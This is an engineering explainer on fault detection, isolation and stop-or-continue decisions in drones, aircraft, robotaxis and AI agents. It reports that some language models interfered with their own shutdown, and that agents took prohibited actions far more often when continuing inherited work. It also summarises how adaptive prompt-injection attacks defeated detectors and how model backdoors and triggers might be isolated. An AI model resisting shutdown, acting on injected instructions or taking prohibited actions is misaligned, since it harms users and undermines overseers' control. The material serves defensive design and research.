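The last column covers tasks without an attack, except for AgentWatcher, whose tasks contained attacks. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside data. This protects the plan but makes it hard to handle tasks that depend on the content of that data. The average run also took 165 seconds instead of 11.

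He and colleagues then ran 61 cases with Gemini 2.5, giving an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and up to 200 attempts per case.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor, a language model that removes injected text | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

MELON looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks but did worst against adapted ones, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a detector will stop adapted ones. AttriGuard's result is much better, but its own designers ran the test, and with only 61 cases the true attack success rate could be between about 2% and 16%. The adapted attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the defence and the user's task, which few real attackers would have.

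*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapted on a much smaller budget. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Some defences held up better, especially those that restrict what the agent can do with untrusted data. For example, a rule that forbids changes to bank details after the agent has read an outside invoice works the same way however the attacker words the invoice.

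## Finding which component is at fault

An alarm often means only that two readings disagree. When the tank's gauge didn't match its flow meters, either could have been wrong, and it took a pressure sensor to show which one was. Engineers trace a fault by looking at which comparisons raised an alarm and which did not.

### The fault signature table

Suppose the inspection drone has three sources for its east-west position: a satellite receiver, a camera that recognises landmarks, and an inertial unit, which works out position from measured accelerations and rotations. The monitor compares them in pairs, using each source as a prediction for another, and raises an alarm if any difference, or residual, exceeds 3 metres. A fault signature table shows which residuals each fault would disturb.

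| Faulty component | Satellite − inertial | Inertial − camera | Satellite − camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Inertial unit | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Camera | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The drone is 100 metres east of its launch point. The satellite receiver reports 108.0 metres, the inertial unit 100.5 and the camera 99.8. The satellite receiver differs from the inertial unit by 7.5 metres and from the camera by 8.2, while the inertial unit and the camera differ by only 0.7, so the satellite receiver is at fault.

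This works because no two rows are alike. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) defines one fault as isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not the second. Faults in real machines often do not meet this condition. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) lists eleven faults in a turbocharged engine monitored with seven residuals. Two of the faults disturbed the same four residuals, and another disturbed none. Adding four residuals fixed both problems, but two other faults disturb all eleven residuals and still cannot be told apart.

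Even a good table describes a best case. *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020) warns that such a table ignores the size of the fault and the errors in the model. Suppose a fault makes the satellite position read 3.5 metres high, while ordinary errors make the inertial unit read 0.7 metres high and the camera 0.4 metres low. The satellite and camera differ by 3.9 metres, which raises an alarm, but the satellite and inertial unit differ by only 2.8 metres, which does not, so no row of the table matches. Because a real fault can fail to raise an expected alarm, a missing alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm.

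Two sources with different errors can set off all three alarms, and then the table can't show which source is right. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls a table "strongly isolating" if it can separate any number of simultaneous faults, for instance because each residual responds to only one fault. Comparisons among three sources can't produce such a table, because every comparison involves at least two of them.

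### When two sources agree on a false value

Now suppose an attacker forges the satellite signal, and the inertial unit takes regular corrections from the satellite receiver, as the backup system did in the aviation cases described earlier. The satellite receiver reports 108.0 metres, the inertial unit 107.6 and the camera 99.8. The differences are 0.4, 7.8 and 8.2, which match the camera's row. A majority vote would therefore disconnect the camera, the only source that was right. The mistake can't be detected from the three readings, because a drone at 108 metres with a faulty camera would produce the same numbers.

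According to *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), the number of simultaneous faults that a system can always identify depends on its components and the checks between them. With three sources that check one another, the system can always identify one fault. With five, it could identify two, but not if a single forged signal can corrupt three of the sources.

*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Autonomous Systems* (Khalastchi, Kalech and Rokach, 2013) describes a program that accounts for shared parts by using a list of the internal systems each sensor depends on. If an aircraft's altimeter starts to drift, the program looks for a sensor that normally moves with it but depends on different systems, such as the GPS altitude. If the GPS altitude is drifting too, the aircraft is probably climbing. Otherwise the program reports a fault, then checks whether other sensors on the altimeter's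 air-pressure system are also faulty, which would suggest that the fault is in that system.

The program detected every fault on 16 simulated flights, with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. Without the list, the false alarm rate was close to 100%. On a laboratory robot, the program detected 25 of 26 faults. It missed the other because a second sensor, on a different system, happened to show the same pattern as the faulty one, which led the program to rule out a fault.

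### The smallest set of faults that explains the readings

A vote gives one answer even when others are possible. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, showed how to find all of them. The engineer writes down how each component behaves when it is healthy. If the observations contradict the assumption that everything is healthy, some of those assumptions must be wrong. A diagnosis is a set of components Δ for which

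description of the system + observations + "every component outside Δ is healthy"

contains no contradiction, and for which no smaller set inside Δ would do. This doesn't always mean the fewest components overall, so a system can have a diagnosis with one component and another with two.

To find the diagnoses, Reiter starts with conflicts, which are groups of components that can't all be healthy. In the forged-signal case, the inertial unit and the camera form one conflict, and the satellite receiver and the camera form another. Every diagnosis must include at least one member of each conflict. The camera alone satisfies this, and so do the satellite receiver and the inertial unit together.

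Engineers usually prefer the diagnosis with a single fault because, as Reiter explains, they expect components to fail independently, which makes two faults at once unlikely. But in the drone, one forged signal corrupts two components, so the two-fault diagnosis could well be more likely.

Reiter's other example is a device with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier gets the numbers 3 and 2, so it should output 6. Adder 1 adds the results of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 adds those of multipliers 2 and 3. Adder 1 outputs 10 instead of 12, while adder 2 correctly outputs 12. There are four diagnoses:

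- multiplier 1
- adder 1
- multipliers 2 and 3
- multiplier 2 and adder 2

Multiplier 2 can't be the only faulty part, because its error would also show up in adder 2's output. But if multiplier 2 outputs 4 and multiplier 3 outputs 8, their errors cancel in adder 2. Accidental faults are unlikely to cancel like this, but an attacker who wanted engineers to replace multiplier 1 could arrange it.

An extra measurement can narrow the search. If there is only one fault, reading the output of multiplier 1 identifies it: a 4 means that the multiplier is faulty, and a 6 means that adder 1 is. A measurement can also make the search harder. If multiplier 2 outputs 5, that rules out all four diagnoses and leaves four new ones, each with three faulty components.

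Anyone who programs this method should use the corrected algorithm from Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), because Reiter's published version can miss some diagnoses.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Large systems have too many components to check every one after each failure. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduce the work by giving each component a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Software combines the contracts into guarantees for the whole system and records which component statements each of these came from. When the system breaks a guarantee, the search goes as follows:

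1. Look up the component statements behind the broken guarantee, and check them against the log.
2. If a component broke its guarantee although its assumptions were true, it is at fault.
3. If one of its assumptions was false, find the component that should have made it true, and check that one in the same way.

One example is loosely based on Alice, Caltech's driverless car in a 2007 competition. The car braked for a junction where three other cars were waiting. Braking tilted its lidars towards the road, so it briefly stopped detecting the other cars. When it detected them again, it treated them as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them.

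In the simplified model, the part that moves the car met its guarantee to go only when the car was first in the queue. The planner also met its guarantee, because it moved the car from fourth place to first after the other cars vanished from its input. Perception's guarantee was to report every car in good visibility. Visibility was good and it didn't report the other cars, so perception was at fault. The lidars were working, though. Graebener and colleagues note that a broken guarantee can also mean that the contract left out a condition, in this case that the car wasn't braking hard.

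The search checked 50 of 656 component statements, or 7.6%. Most of the 656 were unrelated statements that the researchers had added to test whether the method would ignore them, so the search could have to check a much larger share on a real system.

The method needs a complete log, and it can't trace faults that cancel out before they reach the system's output. If a component's assumptions are false, the method also can't show whether the component has a fault of its own, because its contract then allows any behaviour. For perception, the log has to include which cars were really there, and this information is available to a test team but not to a car on the road.

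### Replacing one component at a time

A replacement test doesn't need a contract. Suppose the drone labeled a cracked insulator as undamaged. The engineer first replays the saved picture through the same model, software and computer to confirm that the mistake happens again, then replaces one thing at a time.

| Replacement | Likely location of the fault if the drone now finds the crack |
|---|---|
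| A model known to be good | The original model's weights |
| A new picture of the same insulator | The original picture, for example because of glare or a trigger |
| The previous version of the software | The update, for example in how it resizes pictures |
| Another computer of the same type | The original memory or processor |

A backdoor needs both an altered model and a trigger, so replacing either one makes the drone find the crack. Glare usually fools a good model too, so replacing the model tends not to help. The engineer can also put the suspect part into a healthy drone to see whether the fault appears there. Neither test shows whether someone altered the part deliberately.

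The replacement has to be free of the suspected fault. If the approved model already had the backdoor, a fresh copy will make the same mistake, so the engineer needs an independently built model.

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs outside the models (InfoQ, 2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. The others were a server misconfiguration and a compiler error. Anthropic runs the same models on several kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, which produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* adds that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. A user who asked again would probably have got another bad answer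 and could easily have blamed the model.

### Random outputs and hidden state

Many learned components don't give the same output every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that online models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should always select the most likely token. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. In one of the lab's tests, reported in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. Engineers can remove this variation if they control the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does so, but it runs about 34% slower on average.

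Otherwise, the engineer has to repeat the test. If the original system fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs by luck is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many failure-free runs bring that chance below 5%.

| Failure rate with the original component | Runs needed with the replacement, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The engineer needs more runs if the replacement only makes failures rarer. To have an 80% chance of confirming a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 10%, the engineer needs about 62 runs of each version.

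In a software agent, the part to replace may be a single step. In the invoice case, the call that edits the supplier's record only carries out a decision the agent had already made. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for that decision by rerunning the task from different points. It keeps the steps before a given point, has the same model choose the next step again, and runs the task to the end, repeating this many times. But choosing an early step again also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes how often the run goes wrong. The method found the right steps in small artificial systems where the cause was known.

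*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with several corrected versions and holds the step responsible if at least one of them leads to success. Because outputs are random, a harmless step can meet this test by chance. If an unchanged agent would succeed in 20% of reruns, five replacements of a harmless step have a 67% chance of producing at least one success.

A replay is reliable only if it restores everything that affected the original run, including hidden state such as memory, queues and the position in the sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated agent environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools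 failed 5% of the time and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random sequence, and once that was also restored, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

An engineer who only checked that the copies agreed would have trusted a replay that was wrong. The final scores wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because they were the same in every case. The experiment used a fixed list of actions instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

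### Estimating faults during operation

Engineers can't stop a spacecraft in flight to swap its parts. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han et al., 2026) presents a hybrid method that estimates which parts are failing, and by how much, while the craft operates. A physical model predicts the craft's motion, and sensor readings are used to correct its predictions. Two neural networks estimate the faults, one for the actuators and one for the sensors. Because training can't cover every possible fault, the last layer of each network keeps adjusting in flight through a form of mirror descent. This adjustment rule can take smaller steps for faults that are hard to tell apart, and it favours explanations with few faulty parts.

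Both tests of the method used a simulated spacecraft that turns using four spinning wheels. In the first, one wheel dropped to 50% of its normal effect and another to 25%, with some overlap in time. The second added false readings from two of the three orientation sensors, which were off by up to about 2 degrees. The method estimated the wheel faults more accurately than ordinary gradient descent did. It also kept its fault estimate for the healthy sensor near zero, while the estimate from gradient descent drifted away. The results are promising, but they come from two simulated cases without an attacker and are shown as graphs, with no false alarm rate.

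### Faults that look the same

Each fault pushes the readings, and their rates of change, in a particular direction. Taheri and colleagues also prove that if a combination of other faults can push them in the same direction, no fixed formula applied to the readings at that moment can isolate the fault. Whether other faults can do this may change as the machine moves, so a fault may be isolable only at some moments.

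A simple example is a craft that uses four wheels to turn about three axes. If we observe only how the craft turns, one weak wheel looks the same as some combination of faults in the other three. We could prefer the explanation with the fewest faults and blame the single wheel, but a speed sensor on each wheel would provide actual evidence of which wheels are faulty.

Engineers can check during design whether another sensor would help tell faults apart by adding it to the signature table and seeing which identical rows become different. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) is an example of using this kind of analysis to choose where to put the sensors. In other cases, a record is enough to distinguish the faults without another sensor.

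| Faults that look the same | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| A wrong camera position, or a forged satellite position that the inertial unit has copied | A position from a source that shares no parts or signals with the others, such as a local radio beacon |
| A weak motor, or a command that changed on its way to the motor | Logs of the command at both the controller and the motor |
| A changed model, or changed software around it | Hashes of both from the time of the mistake |
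| A chance error by an agent, or an error caused by something in its memory | The saved memory and random-number position, and enough reruns with and without the memory entry |

If the engineer can't tell which of two components is at fault using any affordable sensor or record, they have to treat the two as a single unit and repair or distrust both.

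## Deciding whether to stop or keep operating

Operators often have to respond to an alarm before anyone knows which component is at fault. A fail-safe system then stops or enters another safe state, while a fail-operational one continues its essential function. Degraded operation is a middle option in which the system continues with less speed, range or authority than usual. For example, a drone that can no longer rely on its satellite receiver could fly home slowly, navigating by camera.

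No system keeps operating after every fault. *Comparison of fail-operational software architectures from the viewpoint of an automotive application* describes fail-operational behaviour as maintaining certain functions, for a certain time, despite certain faults. For example, a car might be able to steer just long enough to reach the side of the road.

### When stopping is safe

The choice depends on whether a safe state exists, how soon the system can reach it, and whom a stop would harm.

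| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | Whom a stop could harm | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked warehouse robot | Motors off | None | Almost nobody, unless it blocks an exit | Stop on any credible alarm |
| Inspection drone | On clear ground | Seconds to minutes | People and traffic below | Fly slowly to a known landing place |
| Airliner in flight | Parked at an airport | Minutes to hours | Everyone aboard | Continue on backup systems and land |
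| Driverless car | Parked out of traffic | Seconds to minutes | Passengers, other drivers, emergency crews | Slow down and pull over |
| Software agent with open transactions | No half-finished changes | Depends on what is open | Anyone waiting for a payment or booking | Start nothing new, then finish or undo what is open |

Whether to stop or keep operating a machine can depend on what it is doing at the time. In November 2025, a flight-control malfunction led Airbus to announce that about 6,000 A320-family jets could not fly without a software fix, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese carriers complete Airbus A320 software fix* (2025) reports. An airline can keep a parked jet on the ground, but a crew in mid-flight has to keep flying until it can land.

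Suppose a software agent is moving $8,000 between two company accounts, and an alarm sounds after it has withdrawn the money but before it has deposited it. Killing the agent then would leave the money in neither account. A safer response is to remove the agent's permission to start anything new, then have a simple, separate program read the log and either complete the deposit or reverse the withdrawal. The agent shouldn't do this itself, because an attacker who had hijacked it could make the repair part of the attack.

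The stop command shouldn't depend on the suspect component either. Some language models that Schlatter and colleagues tested interfered with their own shutdown. Revoking an agent's credentials or cutting power to a robot's motors works whatever the model does.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests arrived much faster than usual, answers came late, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

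In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

Most of the harm fell on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car held up a fire crew heading to a fire, and a third delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it documented these delays individually.

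Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a taxi service prevents new trips, but it doesn't move a car already blocking a street.

A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 12. The backlog grows by 2 a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting, and the next request takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue. Waymo's actual spare capacity is unknown. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

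Waiting for staff to confirm is a sensible rule for one car, because a short stop at a junction is safer than a wrong guess. It works badly when hundreds of cars need the same staff at once. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

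Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in help requests. It can also now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces unnecessary stops, but the setting needs protection because a false blackout notice could make every car in the region less cautious at once.

### The arithmetic of voting

A system that has to keep operating needs spare parts. In two-out-of-three voting, three channels do the same job and a voter accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If each channel fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

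P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001, P is about 0.000003, or 3 in a million. Three channels are then over 300 times as reliable as one.

Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables all three. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The probability becomes approximately

P = βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0000024. The system fails about once in 10,000 cases, and nearly 98% of those failures come from the shared cause.

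| Share of failures with a common cause | System failures per million cases | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 334 times |
| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 | 10 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

A fourth channel would hardly help in the third row, because the shared cause would disable it too.

One compromised update, installed on all three channels, puts the system in the bottom row. The attacker needs only one break-in, at the update server, instead of three. The voter receives three matching answers and reports no disagreement, so an operator who looked only at the voter would think the system was healthy.

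Engineers can reduce this risk by updating one channel at a time. If the new version misbehaves, the two old ones outvote it, and the disagreement reveals the problem. This doesn't stop a backdoor that stays inactive until every channel has it. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) note in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that running an older version beside the latest one is an easy way to get some variety, but isn't appropriate if the new version fixed a safety problem. The same applies to security fixes, since the old version still has the vulnerability.

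Having several teams write the same software separately gives more protection than a single version, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and the programs shared more faults than chance would predict. Separate teams also can't correct a mistake in the requirements they are all given.

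### Three flight computers that shut down together

On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 landed in the rain at Taipei's Songshan airport, and all three of its primary flight-control computers shut down within seconds of touchdown. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings.

Each computer has two channels, one that calculates commands and one that checks them. If the two disagree by more than a set margin, the computer shuts down. At touchdown, the computers switched to the rules for steering on the ground. The first computer's channels were out of sync while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals, so their rudder commands differed by more than the margin and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also out of sync, and the same check shut them down.

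The pilots could still steer, but they had lost the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow an aircraft). They braked manually and stopped 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. The investigators concluded that if the aircraft had touched down farther along the runway, or the runway surface had been worse, it could have run off the end even with maximum braking from the moment the pilots noticed the fault.

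A workshop test found nothing wrong with the first computer. Its check had raised a false alarm, and the same check did so in two more computers. If each computer independently had a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at a landing, all three would shut down together once in 10¹⁸ landings, but this happened once in about 8.7 million flights.

Ashmore and colleagues write that identical software with identical inputs gives no protection against this kind of failure. They list other cases, including the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose main and backup navigation units shut down for the same reason. In both the rocket and the A330, shutting down was a fail-safe response for one unit but dangerous for the whole vehicle. Engineers could let the last working computer ignore such an alarm, but then it would keep operating even if the alarm were true.

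### A simple backup for a complex controller

The backup can also be a different kind of controller from the one it replaces. A learned controller is usually too complex for anyone to verify completely, but a program that only brings a drone to a halt may be simple enough. The two work together like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A guard checks whether the drone would still be able to stop safely after carrying it out.
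3. If so, a selector passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, or if no command arrives in time, the selector switches to the simple controller, which stops the drone.

The guard has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a collision. If the drone is flying towards a pylon at speed v, the selector takes a time τ to react, the drone can brake at a rate a, and its position may be wrong by up to e, the guard must switch before the distance falls to

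d = vτ + v²/(2a) + e

A system moving at 5 metres a second with a reaction time of half a second travels 2.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 2.5 metres a second squared takes another 5 metres, and allowing for a position error of up to 1 metre brings d to 8.5 metres. The guard requires no information about how the learned controller works or what its goal is.

The guard needs to know the drone's true position. If a forged satellite signal makes the pylon seem 8 metres further away than it is, the guard won't switch until the drone is half a metre from it. Proving the guard's program correct doesn't prevent this, because the program applies the right rule to a false number. The guard therefore needs at least one position source that the attacker can't reach through the satellite receiver.

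The guard's limits, the selector, the simple controller, and the wires and messages between the selector and the motors also need protection, because an attacker who can tamper with any of them can defeat the arrangement without touching the learned model. These parts should have their own power and processor, and the learned controller should have no permission to write to them. Their updates should come through a separate process, so that an attacker with one stolen key can't change both the learned controller and its guard.

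A control system and the system that monitors it can share a weakness that goes unnoticed. In 2011, a Dassault Falcon 7X business jet was flying over Malaysia when one of its main control surfaces moved to a position that nobody had commanded. *Serious incident to a Dassault Falcon 7X registered HB-JFN*, the report by the French investigation agency BEA, traces this to a brazing error in a metal joint, which caused undetected failures in both the control system and its monitoring system. BEA noted that the certification rules didn't explicitly require the two to be independent.

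### Do guards waste the machine's autonomy?

Atkinson objected to such guards, arguing that ill-informed attempts to constrain an autonomous system from outside sacrifice its most important strength, its ability to "perform in ways we cannot a priori anticipate". For instance, a rule that keeps the drone 10 metres from every pylon would stop it from finding an angle at 6 metres that shows a hidden crack.

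The same unpredictability is also an argument for guards. If nobody can anticipate what the controller will do, engineers can't test all of it in advance, and they can fully check only the limit on its results. Atkinson himself concedes that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently autonomous system will follow its stated policies. A good guard also leaves most choices open. The stopping-distance rule lets the drone approach a pylon from any direction, and sets no minimum distance if the drone flies slowly enough.

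His objection is convincing against crude limits, but much less so against limits that follow from physics. It also has some force where safety is hard to define. Engineers can write a formula for avoiding a pylon but not for giving honest advice, so a guard on a software agent usually has to restrict actions such as payments and deletions and leave the agent's words unchecked.

### Four designs for a driverless car

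Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four ways of building a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. One uses three channels and voting. The other three combine a main driving system with a backup that can bring the car to a stop, but they check them differently:

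- In the single-monitor design, one monitor checks both the main system and the backup.
- In the layered design, each has its own checker.
- In AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits for the main system, and nothing checks the backup's output.

The researchers calculated how each design would degrade if every complex part failed on average once in 100,000 hours. In the baseline, 12.5% of those failures came from common causes, and 30% made a part give wrong output instead of going silent. When no driving system was usable, the car carried out an emergency stop it had planned and stored earlier, which worked 85% of the time.

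Voting can also force the car to stop when all three channels are healthy, because they use different software to avoid common faults and can therefore disagree. For example, one may plan to pass an obstacle on the left, another to pass it on the right and the third to brake. Each plan may be safe, but without a majority the car has to stop. The researchers tried several rates of disagreement, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

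| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Time in service | Share of cars that eventually end in a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, rare disagreement | Close to the single monitor at first, then lower | Among the longest | Among the lowest |
| Layered | Highest | Medium | About the same as voting with rare disagreement |
| Single monitor | Second highest by the end | Short | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Lower than the single monitor | Short | Highest |
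| Voting, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Higher than voting with rare disagreement |

Designs that keep operating after a fault stay in service longer, but further faults can build up until the car does something dangerous. The single-monitor design avoids this by stopping after any one failure, but it takes the car off the road sooner. When disagreement is frequent, voting is the worst choice for both safety and service, because the car keeps relying on an emergency stop that sometimes fails.

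The last column overstates the danger of continuing because the model includes no repairs. A real operator would fix a car after its first detected fault, long before a second or third became likely. The results for 35,000 hours (four years of continuous driving) are probably more relevant. In those results, the layered design was the safest, even though it can keep driving after its backup fails. It would be a good choice for handling accidental faults if the operator makes repairs promptly.

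Attacks could change that ranking. An attacker would usually want a channel to give wrong output rather than go silent. When Drago and colleagues raised the share of wrong output from 10% to 50%, unsafe endings became more common in the layered and voting designs but hardly changed in the other two. This favours stopping early when an attack is likely. But the model contains no attacker, and it assumes that selectors and voters fail only by going silent and never share a cause of failure. Nobody has checked its results against real cars.

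### When an attacker wants the system to stop

Stopping early is less attractive if an attacker can choose when the system stops. No attack caused the San Francisco jam, but the jam showed that cars can block a street while following their own safety rules. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake. An attacker who could trigger the same cautious behaviour could block streets without taking control of any car.

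Stopping can give an attacker the same result as a hijacking. If a drone always lands immediately where it is when its position sources disagree, someone who forges a satellite signal can choose where it lands and may be waiting there to collect it. A better design would have the drone climb, ignore the satellite receiver and fly home by camera.

Making monitors more sensitive therefore makes it easier for an attacker to provoke a stop, in addition to causing more false alarms. Engineers can require a second, independent sign of trouble before a disruptive stop, and use a milder response in the meantime. On the first alarm, a car could slow to 20 miles per hour and leave more space, then pull over if the alarm persists. Slowing down limits the damage if the alarm is real, while blocking less traffic than a stop would if it is false.

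The attacker may also corrupt the backup first and then provoke the switch. The corruption is hard to notice because a backup that seldom runs rarely shows its faults. In the AD-EYE model, a backup that had started to give wrong output could go undetected while the car drove on, and it became dangerous only when it took over. As a precaution, operators can run the backup continuously, disconnected from the motors, and compare its planned stops with the guard's limits. They can also let it control the machine briefly in a safe place. Neither test would reveal a backdoor that waits for a trigger, so the backup should be simple enough for engineers to inspect line by line.

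Some security measures threaten safe operation. Schmidt, Dannebaum and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity in the Context of Fail-Operational Systems*, point out that safety and security requirements can contradict each other, especially where staying available is itself a safety goal. For example, if a fault erases the key a steering controller uses to authenticate messages while the vehicle is in a bend, the controller will reject genuine commands as well as forged ones. If it accepted unauthenticated commands instead, the vehicle could still be steered, but an attacker could cause the fault in order to send forged commands. A better design has the controller reject the commands and bring the vehicle to a stop along a short path that it received and authenticated just before the fault.

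Checks on software raise the same conflict. If the drone's flight program fails its hash check on the ground, the drone should not take off. But if the flight computer restarts at 60 metres and the check fails, not loading the program would make the drone fall. Engineers can avoid this conflict by keeping a small, approved landing program in memory that ordinary updates can't change, and checking it before every flight.

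## Tracing and containing faults that spread between AI, software and networks

An inspection drone that lands safely after an alarm may already have passed false data to other systems. Suppose a fleet of 20 drones shares a map, and a forged satellite signal made one of them record a pylon eight metres from its true position. Grounding that drone does not correct the map, so the other 19 will use the wrong position. This is a cascading fault, in which a fault in one component causes faults in others.

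### How a fault crosses over

Wrong data spreads when the next component accepts it as valid. Hugues and Cancila recount an example in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (2022). In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, a relief valve received a command to close but stayed open. The control-room display showed the command instead of the valve's actual position, so the operators made wrong decisions. Language-model agents are prone to the same mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a person might question a colleague's dubious result, while an agent typically accepts such a result and builds on it.

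Components can also fail together because they rely on the same service. On 19 October 2025, two copies of an automated program at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, interfered with each other while updating network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this left the address record for a widely used database service empty, so customers' programs and many of AWS's own services in the region could no longer connect to it.

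Automatic retries then prolonged the trouble. AWS restored the record in under three hours, but the program that manages its servers had to reconnect to a huge number of them. The attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout queued another attempt. The program made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines.

A brief interruption can leave a service overloaded long after it ends. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, normally receives 90, and stops for a minute. When it returns, 5,400 senders are waiting. If each retries every ten seconds, they add 540 requests a second to the normal 90. The backlog may never clear if the service keeps processing requests that the senders have already abandoned and resent.

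AI and ordinary software that share a processor can disturb each other. Hugues and Cancila describe how a robot's navigation program could take so much computing time that other programs miss their deadlines. Faults can also start in the physical parts. A second survey titled *SoK*, on resilience in machines that combine software and hardware, describes an attack in which a sound makes a drone's gyroscope vibrate. The gyroscope then gives false rotation readings, which pass through the position estimate to the controller and destabilise the drone.

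Retraining can make a temporary fault permanent. If glare leads the defect-recognition model to label 100 cracked insulators as sound, and the company trains the next version on those labels, the new version may miss similar cracks even in good light. Agents can also pass on corrupted output without retraining. *EVOMAL* (2026) models how coding agents copy planted text into their own work, where later rounds can pick it up.

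Faults can also spread through trust between agents. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) told agents to continue unfinished work in which a previous agent seemed to have already chosen a prohibited action. Across four model setups, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and 40% to 95% of inherited ones. Inherited work was also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to cause harm than a direct request for the same action. The researchers produced the unsafe work with a modified model and tested a single handover rather than a chain.

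### Drawing the dependency graph

To trace such faults, engineers draw a dependency graph, with a box for each component and an arrow to every component that uses its output. They then mark what each arrow does to an error. For the drone fleet, part of the graph might look like this:

| Arrow | What happens to a wrong value | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver to drone's position estimate | The monitor compares it with the camera | Checked |
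| Drone to shared map | The map accepts any entry in the right format | Passed on |
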